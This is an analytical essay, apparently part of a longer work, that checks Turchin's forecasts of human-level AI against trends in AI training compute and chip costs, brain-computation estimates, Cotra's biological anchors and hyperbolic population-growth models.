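Turchin argues that computing power for AI grows much faster than Moore's law because three trends multiply: better chips, bigger research budgets and chips specialized for AI. In his 2019 article, he points to two Nvidia computers. The DGX-1 of 2017 cost $149,000. The DGX-2 of 2018 cost $400,000 and reportedly trained networks ten times faster, which is nearly a fourfold gain in training speed per dollar in one year.

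He also cites "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, but gives it two very different values. In 2019 he put it at a 4- to 10-fold gain a year. In 2021 he put it at 25-fold in five years, which is 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling time of about 1.1 years, a figure Epoch AI also calculates. Even the low end of his 2019 range would give a thousandfold gain over five years.

Turchin cites and rejects an opposing estimate from AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which is that the price of computation falls tenfold every 10 to 16 years, so that a dollar buys 15 to 26 per cent more computation each year. AI Impacts based this on the theoretical top speeds and launch prices of GPUs and similar processors, mostly taken from Wikipedia. As a check, it used archived rankings of GPUs by value for money, which gave a tenfold improvement every 12 years. Over the previous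 quarter of a century, the price had fallen tenfold about every four years.

Turchin objects that a GPU's price is only part of the cost. He says that between 2010 and 2020 the best GPUs became about a thousand times faster and rose in price from 100 to 10,000 dollars, so a dollar bought ten times as much computation, just as AI Impacts would predict. But each GPU also needs a computer around it, for which he allows about 1,000 dollars. On those prices the whole system went from 1,100 dollars to 11,000, and a dollar bought a hundred times as much. (Turchin himself writes 6,000 for the later system, which doesn't fit his own figures.)

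In the 2010s, developers saved money by spreading the cost of the rest of the system over a faster GPU, but they can't repeat that gain. By 2020 the GPU made up about 90 per cent of the system's cost, which left almost nothing more to save this way.

Later data mostly support Turchin on price. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's 2016 P100 after inflation but is roughly 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in about nine years. AI Impacts' rate would have given a 4- to 8-fold gain over that period, and doubling every two years would have given about 23-fold. The results differ partly because AI Impacts counted operations on 32-bit numbers, while AI developers moved to shorter, less precise numbers and to circuits built for them. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits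 is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Price-performance doesn't improve smoothly, though. It rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For 2023 to 2025 as a whole, Epoch's interval for the yearly gain is 36 to 66 per cent. *Progress of computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. So AI chips have improved modestly faster than Moore's law, and the much faster growth that impressed Turchin came from larger budgets.

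### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and on to 2025

In May 2018 OpenAI announced that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (Turchin's figure of 3.5 months comes from the post's original wording, which AI Impacts quotes.) Compute would have grown sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. The series ends in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself.

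OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it wouldn't in the short term. We can check by carrying it forward. Multiplying AlexNet's compute by 300,000 gives about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. From October 2017 to July 2025 is 93 months, or 27.4 doublings, so the largest run in July 2025 should have used

$$1.5 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{93/3.4} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}.$$

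The largest published estimate for a real run is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released that month. The extrapolation is about 50,000 times too high. The predicted run would have taken about 120 years on all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

The actual doubling time over those years was about eight months, but growth was very uneven. GPT-3 used about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. Growth therefore fell below the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it, and rapid growth resumed with language models.

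The 3.4-month doubling trend broke because the early growth relied on changes that developers could make only once. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards that a student could afford. Within five years, developers had learned to spread a run over hundreds of chips, and Google had built its own chips. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year per dollar, spending has to grow nearly eightfold. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of the time cost single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, eightfold yearly growth would reach $1 trillion in about six years, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget. OpenAI said that cost would eventually end the trend, and Turchin cited the world budget as evidence that there was room to grow by two or three orders of magnitude. At the 2018 pace, spending would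 have grown a thousandfold in less than three and a half years.

### Growth since 2020

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. Growth in recent years is less certain than that interval suggests. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that Epoch's interval for 2022 to 2024 alone was 1.5- to 11.8-fold, because most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal. A year after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest known training run, although fivefold growth would have produced a run of $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by then. Perhaps nobody had trained a model with that much computing power, or perhaps a developer had and outsiders couldn't tell.

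The total supply of chips is easier to track, because companies report sales. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Each H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that new capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

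If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about $6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days at a third of their top speed, or 115 times Grok 4's compute. At these growth rates, the largest run would need the entire supply after about seven years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30 per cent of the working chips at the end of 2025, and they also need chips to serve customers. If a single developer can put at most a tenth of the supply into one run, fivefold growth has to end around 2029.

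### The chips that Turchin expected

Turchin hoped that new kinds of chip would keep computing power growing after transistors stopped shrinking. In 2019 he divided AI hardware into epochs and suggested that neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips might take over from about 2019. Quantum computers or in-memory computation, which does the arithmetic where the data are stored, might follow. He also expected optical chips, which compute with light, to reach the mass market after the 2020s.

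None of these has a noticeable role in training large models. Epoch's price data cover 24 chips that account for most of the AI computing power sold from 2023 to 2025. All 24 are conventional digital processors from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Neuromorphic chips remain research machines. Optical links carry data between chips, but the chips still do their arithmetic electronically.

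In-memory computation was a sensible hope, because moving data is still a bottleneck. Epoch AI found that chips' speed doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read their memory, doubled only about every four. At these rates, speed rises about 11-fold over eight years and bandwidth about 4-fold, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data unless programmers find ways to reuse it.

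Many of the promises on Turchin's list came from manufacturers and had dates. Intel, for example, promised to speed up neural networks a hundredfold by 2020 with its Nervana chips, but stopped developing them that year. Turchin warned that start-ups might not deliver, but he sometimes overestimated chips too. He credits a Graphcore chip with about 100 petaflops (a petaflop is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second), but the figures he quotes, 1,216 cores at 100 gigaflops each, come to 0.12 petaflops. Progress came instead from less dramatic changes that he also mentioned, such as specialized circuits and several chips in one package. Forecasters should probably give little weight to a promised thousandfold gain until the chip is on sale.

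### Money, power, memory, text and time

Rising spending is now the largest source of growth in computing power for AI, and it is getting harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold from a yearly rate of 40 billion dollars, it would pass 2.5 trillion a year by late 2029, which no company could plausibly raise. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also under financial strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on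 savings, borrow or find investors.

Electricity limits where and how quickly developers can build. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI estimated that they drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt.

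A shortage of memory can hold up a training run even when processors are plentiful, because a large model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it, and memory per chip has doubled only about every four years. Text is also scarce. Under the Chinchilla result described earlier, a developer should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the amount people write grows far more slowly. Developers can partly get around this by training models on problems whose answers a program can check, which requires less human writing.

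Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can predict most of the capacity available in 2028 from what is under construction in 2026. It also reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At the recent pace, the record would be about 6 million by then, so growth in site size will slow unless someone has a bigger project. Developers may also deliberately slow down, as some did in 2026 when they paused training over safety.

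### Ord on the cost of inference

In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Much of his concern is with inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. Developers pay for a training run once and spread the cost over all their users, but when a model does better by reasoning for longer, the extra reasoning costs money every time. Progress that comes from longer reasoning can therefore become too expensive to use, even if it raises benchmark scores as much as better training would.

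The data on costs weaken this argument but do not refute it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. They also warn that much recent progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, which is close to Ord's point. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, because newer hardware is better suited to running agents.

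Last year's abilities can get cheaper while the newest ones cost more. A planner worried about the earliest date should probably care less about price than a business would, because a government or a rich criminal group might pay a thousand dollars for a task that no ordinary customer would buy at that price. If a dangerous ability costs 10 million dollars to use, a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price brings it down to between 100,000 and 400,000 dollars two years later.

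### How much would slower growth delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what happens to time horizons if compute grows more slowly. In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by $A$, the efficiency of the algorithms:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If $E$ is the compute used for experiments, then

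$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This can stay constant only if $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. Write $g$ for a growth rate and $\gamma$ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when $AC$ rises by 1 per cent. If experiments take a fixed share of all compute, then

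$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C.$$

So halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because slower growth in compute also slows the search for better algorithms.

To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the horizon within each family. This rose to 95 per cent when they replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss. They consider these results consistent with their theory but not decisive.

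They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50 per cent horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 per cent horizon reaches it seven years later than it otherwise would. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that, in their forecast, doubling the doubling time delays one-month tasks by 4.8 years, whereas halving today's horizon delays them by only 0.6 years.

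The model assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research on algorithms. This excludes the case that matters most for an early date, in which AI systems do the research and improve the algorithms without needing many more chips. Recent data also fit the model poorly. Growth in new AI computing capacity fell from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year from 2024, while time horizons began to grow faster. Strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in time horizons therefore looks doubtful, though the data don't refute it, because chips sold are not the same as one company's research compute.

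A slowdown that starts in 2028 would also have little effect on the earliest dates. At the four-month doubling time, the 50 per cent horizon passes one month in May 2027, before the slowdown begins. Without the slowdown, it would reach one working year in August 2028. Halving the growth rate from January 2028 would delay that by about seven months. Slower growth in compute is therefore a good reason to move a median later, but a much weaker reason to move a 5 per cent date later.

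### Algorithms and effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. Effective compute is the raw compute that would have been needed for the same performance without the new algorithms, and it is the product $AC$ in the model above. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. It therefore doubles every 3.2 months, slightly faster than the growth in raw compute that OpenAI reported in 2018.

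The threefold figure is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold from their two model families. They compare this with a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to 1.8- to 5.3-fold per year. Over five years, the top of this range gives about 220 times as much effective compute as the bottom.

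Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what they include. Gundlach's 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price includes cheaper chips. Removing a 1.5-fold hardware gain leaves 3.4- to 6.7-fold, some of which may come from lower profit margins. MacAskill and Moorhouse add another threefold a year for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of tools, which brings their total to over 30-fold. The threefold figure rests on an informal estimate by Anthropic. Such improvements seem hard to measure well, since a method that helps greatly on one kind of task may do nothing for another.

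### What hardware growth can bound

Turchin concluded that large companies already had enough hardware for human-level AI and that algorithms had become the main limit. If so, we can't estimate the date from further growth in hardware. That growth could still bring the date forward by making experiments cheaper and letting more groups try. This is a reason to raise the yearly chance by some unknown amount, but he gives no way to convert it into a quantile.

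Someone who thinks dangerous AI needs much more compute than today's models use can get a firmer result. If a developer used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for Hyperion in January 2028, for 100 days at a third of their top speed, the training run would use about $10^{28}$ FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's compute. Fivefold yearly growth would require nearly three times as much, so the developer would have to train for most of a year or link several sites.

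By then, algorithms will have improved for two and a half years since Grok 4. At threefold a year, the run would be equivalent to about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP with 2025 methods, and at the top of Ho's range about $7 \times 10^{29}$. A forecaster who was sure that dangerous AI needs $10^{30}$ FLOP by 2025 methods could rule out its arrival from such a run in early 2028. If improvements after training added another threefold a year, that forecaster could no longer rule it out, and a forecaster who thinks $10^{27}$ FLOP is enough could not rule it out even without them. Data on chips and budgets can limit how large a run will be by a given date, but not how large it needs to be, which forecasters have mostly tried to estimate from the human brain.

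## Comparing computers with the human brain

Forecasters usually base their estimates of the computing power AI requires on the brain, the only known system that can do everything human-level AI would have to do. They estimate how many FLOP per second a computer needs to match a brain, then work out when such a computer will exist or become affordable. The published estimates in common use run from about $3 \times 10^{13}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, a factor of more than 300 billion. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists a wider range, from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$.

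### How to count a brain's FLOP

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough treatment, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In a shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he explains that he gives most weight to counting signals between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal that crosses a synapse, the total is

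$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

He thinks this probably also covers learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling, though scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron would give $10^{21}$ for the whole brain.

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to scale up from a part whose job a program can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs $10^9$ calculations per second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is $10^3$ to $10^6$ times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or energy use, which gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Neural networks that predict its output need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, and scaling those up gives $10^{16}$ to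 $10^{20}$. Estimates based on the retina therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 million. Carlsmith also scaled up from the visual cortex and got $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$, but he calls his two main inputs "very made-up".

Physics offers a rough ceiling. Erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules in a warm brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

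$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}.$$

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, no computer using no more power than the brain could exceed $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second. In theory, a computer could exceed this limit by avoiding most erasures.

The last method infers the brain's computing power from its communication speed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how fast the brain moves information, using a measure designed for supercomputers. Eight supercomputers had fairly similar ratios of computation to communication, and a brain with the same ratio would perform $0.9 \times 10^{16}$ to $34 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains share that ratio.

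Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. The much higher estimates are mostly for copying the brain's biology. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. Of the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible, the most demanding includes the cells' chemistry and needs $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, over a thousand times the physical ceiling above. A commenter on the AI Impacts page compares this to simulating a few thousand molecules, which takes a powerful computer even though the molecules compute less than an old home-computer chip.

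Grace (2015) worked out when each estimate would make a machine cheaper to run than a worker paid 100 dollars an hour, if the price of computation fell tenfold every four years:

| Estimate | FLOP per second | Cheaper than the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $3 \times 10^{13}$ | 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil, imitating the brain's functions | $10^{16}$ | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of firing neurons | $10^{18}$ | 2027 |
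| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells | $10^{22}$ | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | $10^{25}$ | 2055 |

The hardware trend is the same in every row, so the 46-year spread comes entirely from the choice of brain estimate.

### Turchin's threshold

In 2019 Turchin quoted a median estimate of the brain's computing power of roughly $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second. As with dates, he did not want to plan around a median, so he chose $10^{16}$ as a "safety margin", the level above which human-level performance becomes possible. Machines had already passed that level. Google's standard pod of AI chips reached $1.1 \times 10^{16}$, and the Summit supercomputer reached $2 \times 10^{17}$, or $3 \times 10^{18}$ on the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. Five of Nvidia's DGX-2 computers would roughly match the Google pod for two million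 dollars, which a start-up could afford.

If a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{16}$ operations per second, ten H100 chips could match it, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could match two million brains. If the figure is $10^{25}$, all of those chips together would provide 0.2 per cent of the computing power of one brain.

Turchin's figure is less cautious than he intended. The median he quotes seems to be AI Impacts' range from the communication method. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) warns that this range does not reflect doubts about the method itself, so its lower end is not a 10 per cent quantile. Moravec's estimate is 300 times lower than Turchin's threshold, and Carlsmith thinks a tenth of that threshold is probably enough. A planner who wanted a safety margin would have set the threshold below $10^{15}$, which a single H100 now reaches.

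A deeper problem with using the brain as a safety margin is that it shows only that some amount of computation is enough, given the right software. It can't show that less would be safe. Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better engineer might need fewer. Narrow dangerous AI might need far less computation than a brain, since it doesn't have to do everything a brain does.

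### After the threshold has passed

The probability that dangerous AI has arrived by date $t$ can be split into two factors:

$$F(t) = h(t) \times s(t).$$

Here $h(t)$ is the probability that enough hardware exists by time $t$, and $s(t)$ is the probability that, given enough hardware, somebody has also found the software by then. When $h$ is close to zero, a forecaster can rule out an early date from hardware alone. Once $h$ reaches 0.9, raising it further can increase $F$ by at most a ninth, so $F$ depends almost entirely on $s$. The brain comparison is then compatible with dangerous AI today but doesn't provide a date for it.

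Grace noted that if machines had the brain's computing power for years and human-level AI did not follow, this would be evidence that hardware is not overwhelmingly important. How much this evidence should change a forecast depends on how sure we are that machines have reached that level. In 2017 AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that hardware as powerful as a brain already existed at no greater cost than a human worker.

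Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 50 per cent probability that AI follows soon after sufficient hardware. If there is a 30 per cent chance that such hardware has existed for long enough, the absence of AI lowers that probability to 41 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, it falls to 9 per cent. So the more confident Turchin is that the hardware suffices, the more strongly the absence of AI suggests that something else is missing, and he doesn't estimate how long that will take to find.

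### Running a mind and training one

Turchin's threshold is the computing power needed to *run* a human-level system, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that used about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture but $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. Turchin acknowledges that even a correct model of a mind would need an extensive education, but his threshold doesn't include the computing power for that.

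A person's upbringing gives one estimate of how much computation that education might take. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in the first 32 years of life (about a billion seconds). *On AI and Compute* discusses a similar milestone proposed by a writer named Carey, the computation needed to run a brain for 18 years. With that much, an AI might match an 18-year-old if its algorithm learned as well as a brain does. On Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power, the milestone is only $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used almost nine times as much in 2017 to learn only Go.

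Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used such comparisons to build a full forecast for transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using six approaches she calls "anchors". The medians and weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the last column compares each median with the estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of Grok 4, the largest known training run.

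| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% | 200,000 |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 2 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 200 trillion |

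Cotra assigns the other 10 per cent to the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The evolution anchor is the total computation of every nervous system in history, assuming that the average animal's nervous system computes as much as a nematode worm's. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They use the formula

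$$C = f \times H \times D,$$

where $f$ is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience, $H$ is the "effective horizon" in seconds, and $D$ is the number of training examples. Cotra sets $f$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the brain. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. It may be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company, so it is a different quantity from METR's time horizon. With a horizon of 30 seconds and $3 \times 10^{14}$ examples, about one for each parameter in her median model, the formula gives the $10^{32}$ in the table. Cotra considers horizons from one second to several years plausible and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty.

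These anchors assume that machines learn far less efficiently than people. The short-horizon anchor amounts to running the model for $10^{16}$ seconds, whereas a person reaches age 32 in $10^9$ seconds. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out the same gap of about seven orders of magnitude. If someone discovered how to make machines learn as efficiently as a child, most of the requirements in Cotra's table would no longer apply.

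### The lifetime anchor and today's training runs

The largest AI training runs have already far exceeded the unadjusted human-lifetime estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-3 used about a third of a lifetime in 2020, Google's PaLM used two and a half lifetimes by 2022, and Grok 4 used 500. Cotra had expected one lifetime to be too little, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She multiplied the estimate by about a thousand, then raised the median further to $10^{28}$, partly because the lower figure implied too high a probability that systems of the time would already be transformative.

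Grok 4's training used a twentieth of that median, but it benefited from five years of better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the training was equivalent to about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 methods, 12 times the median. Even at 1.8-fold a year, the bottom of the range in the previous section, it was equivalent to $9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, close to the median. So developers have probably reached the lifetime anchor too, without producing transformative AI.

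Using the threefold rate, the next anchor still requires about 800 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, it would reach that anchor by early 2028. That growth would require training runs much larger than Grok 4's very soon.

Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8 per cent chance before 2030, a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a median of 2052. She thought the early probability was too high because unforeseen obstacles, such as regulation, could cause delays. The error has since turned out to be mainly in the other direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual one.

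Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year when the real figure was nearer 200 per cent. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Updating the growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of her model moves its median from 2043 to 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a median of about 2090 when forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament are entered into Cotra's model. Forecasters can therefore use much the same anchors and get medians 60 years apart if they disagree about how fast compute and algorithms will improve.

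### Does equal hardware bring equal ability?

The history of the field is the best argument for watching compute. Epoch AI points out that many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. It reported in 2022 that training compute had grown ten billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms for image recognition had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. Larger training runs also brought fairly predictable gains, and mostly still do.

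Turchin's biological arguments are weaker. He notes that animals with more neurons in the cortex tend to be more capable, and that people have 21 billion. But he also mentions a whale with 37 billion, which weakens the case for inferring ability from neuron count. He adds that researchers could eventually scan a brain and simulate it, even without new ideas. But that would take $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, so it can't support a threshold of $10^{16}$.

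A brain-like computer also needs more than FLOP. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that matching the brain's computation could cost as little as two dollars an hour, but matching its communication would cost at least 4,700 dollars an hour. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that $10^{14}$ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper bound for AGI, which would put AGI within reach of a gaming graphics card. A commenter objects that such cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while signals in the brain are sparse. Dettmers (2015), by contrast, used his own estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

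Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejects the whole approach because nobody knows the brain's algorithm, and he sees no reason why an artificial one should need a similar amount of computation. *Moore's Law* illustrates the point with cars, which move without leg muscles, and planes, which fly without flapping their wings. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new method that no trend in algorithmic efficiency would capture. Astral Codex Ten judges that this had not happened by early 2026, but that he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's 2050s. His objection to the anchors doesn't depend on that prediction, because if a different algorithm could need a thousand times more computation than the brain or a thousand times less, matching the brain's FLOP has no special significance.

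Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the method overemphasises computing power but is still useful, because it gives a loose range and was never meant to give an exact date. This is a fair defence of the later end of the range, since it would be surprising if developers could afford as much computation as evolution used and couldn't build transformative AI. The early end is harder to defend, because the lowest anchor rests on a guess about how much worse machines are than children at learning, and the largest training runs have probably passed it.

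## Hyperbolic models of population, growth and big history

Turchin also uses evidence from long-run history, which does not depend on data about computers. Several writers have fitted curves to human population growth or the pace of major historical changes and found that the curves reach infinity within a few decades of the present. Turchin collects four such singularity dates and claims that they all converge around 2030.

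| Forecast | Original date | Turchin's update |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | – |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 2030 |
| Alexander Panov, building on Igor Diakonov | 2004 | 2024 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2006 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Mean | 2019–2025 | 2030 |

The original dates converge only loosely, ranging from 2004 to 2040. One comes from Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who didn't fit a curve but said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Turchin also expects wars and other catastrophes in the last years before a singularity, so he puts human-level AI and the start of this turbulence around 2025.

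### From a growth rule to a date

All hyperbolic models use some version of the rule

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,N^{1+k},$$

which is how Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes von Foerster's model. Here $N$ is the population, and the percentage growth rate is $aN^k$. Growth is exponential if $k$ is zero and hyperbolic if $k$ is positive. Dividing both sides by $N^{1+k}$ and integrating from a starting date $t_0$, when the population is $N_0$, gives

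$$N^{-k} = N_0^{-k} - a\,k\,(t - t_0).$$

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a finite date, when $N$ has to be infinite. That is the singularity date:

$$t_s = t_0 + \frac{1}{k\,a N_0^{k}}, \qquad N(t) = \bigl[a\,k\,(t_s - t)\bigr]^{-1/k}.$$

Since $aN_0^k$ is the initial growth rate, $g_0$, the time to reach infinity is $1/(k g_0)$. A population initially growing at 2 per cent a year reaches infinity in 50 years if $k = 1$ and in 100 years if $k = 0.5$. The date therefore depends on how fast the quantity is growing now and how strongly growth responds to size. The current growth rate is usually easy to measure, but $k$ has to be estimated from a long record, and fitting the model requires assuming that $k$ stays constant.

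### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. Their result was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The exponent 0.99 corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.01. The root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the curve was about 7 per cent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his co-authors chose Friday the 13th for the title of their article in *Science*. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

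The formula gives these populations, in billions:

| Year | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
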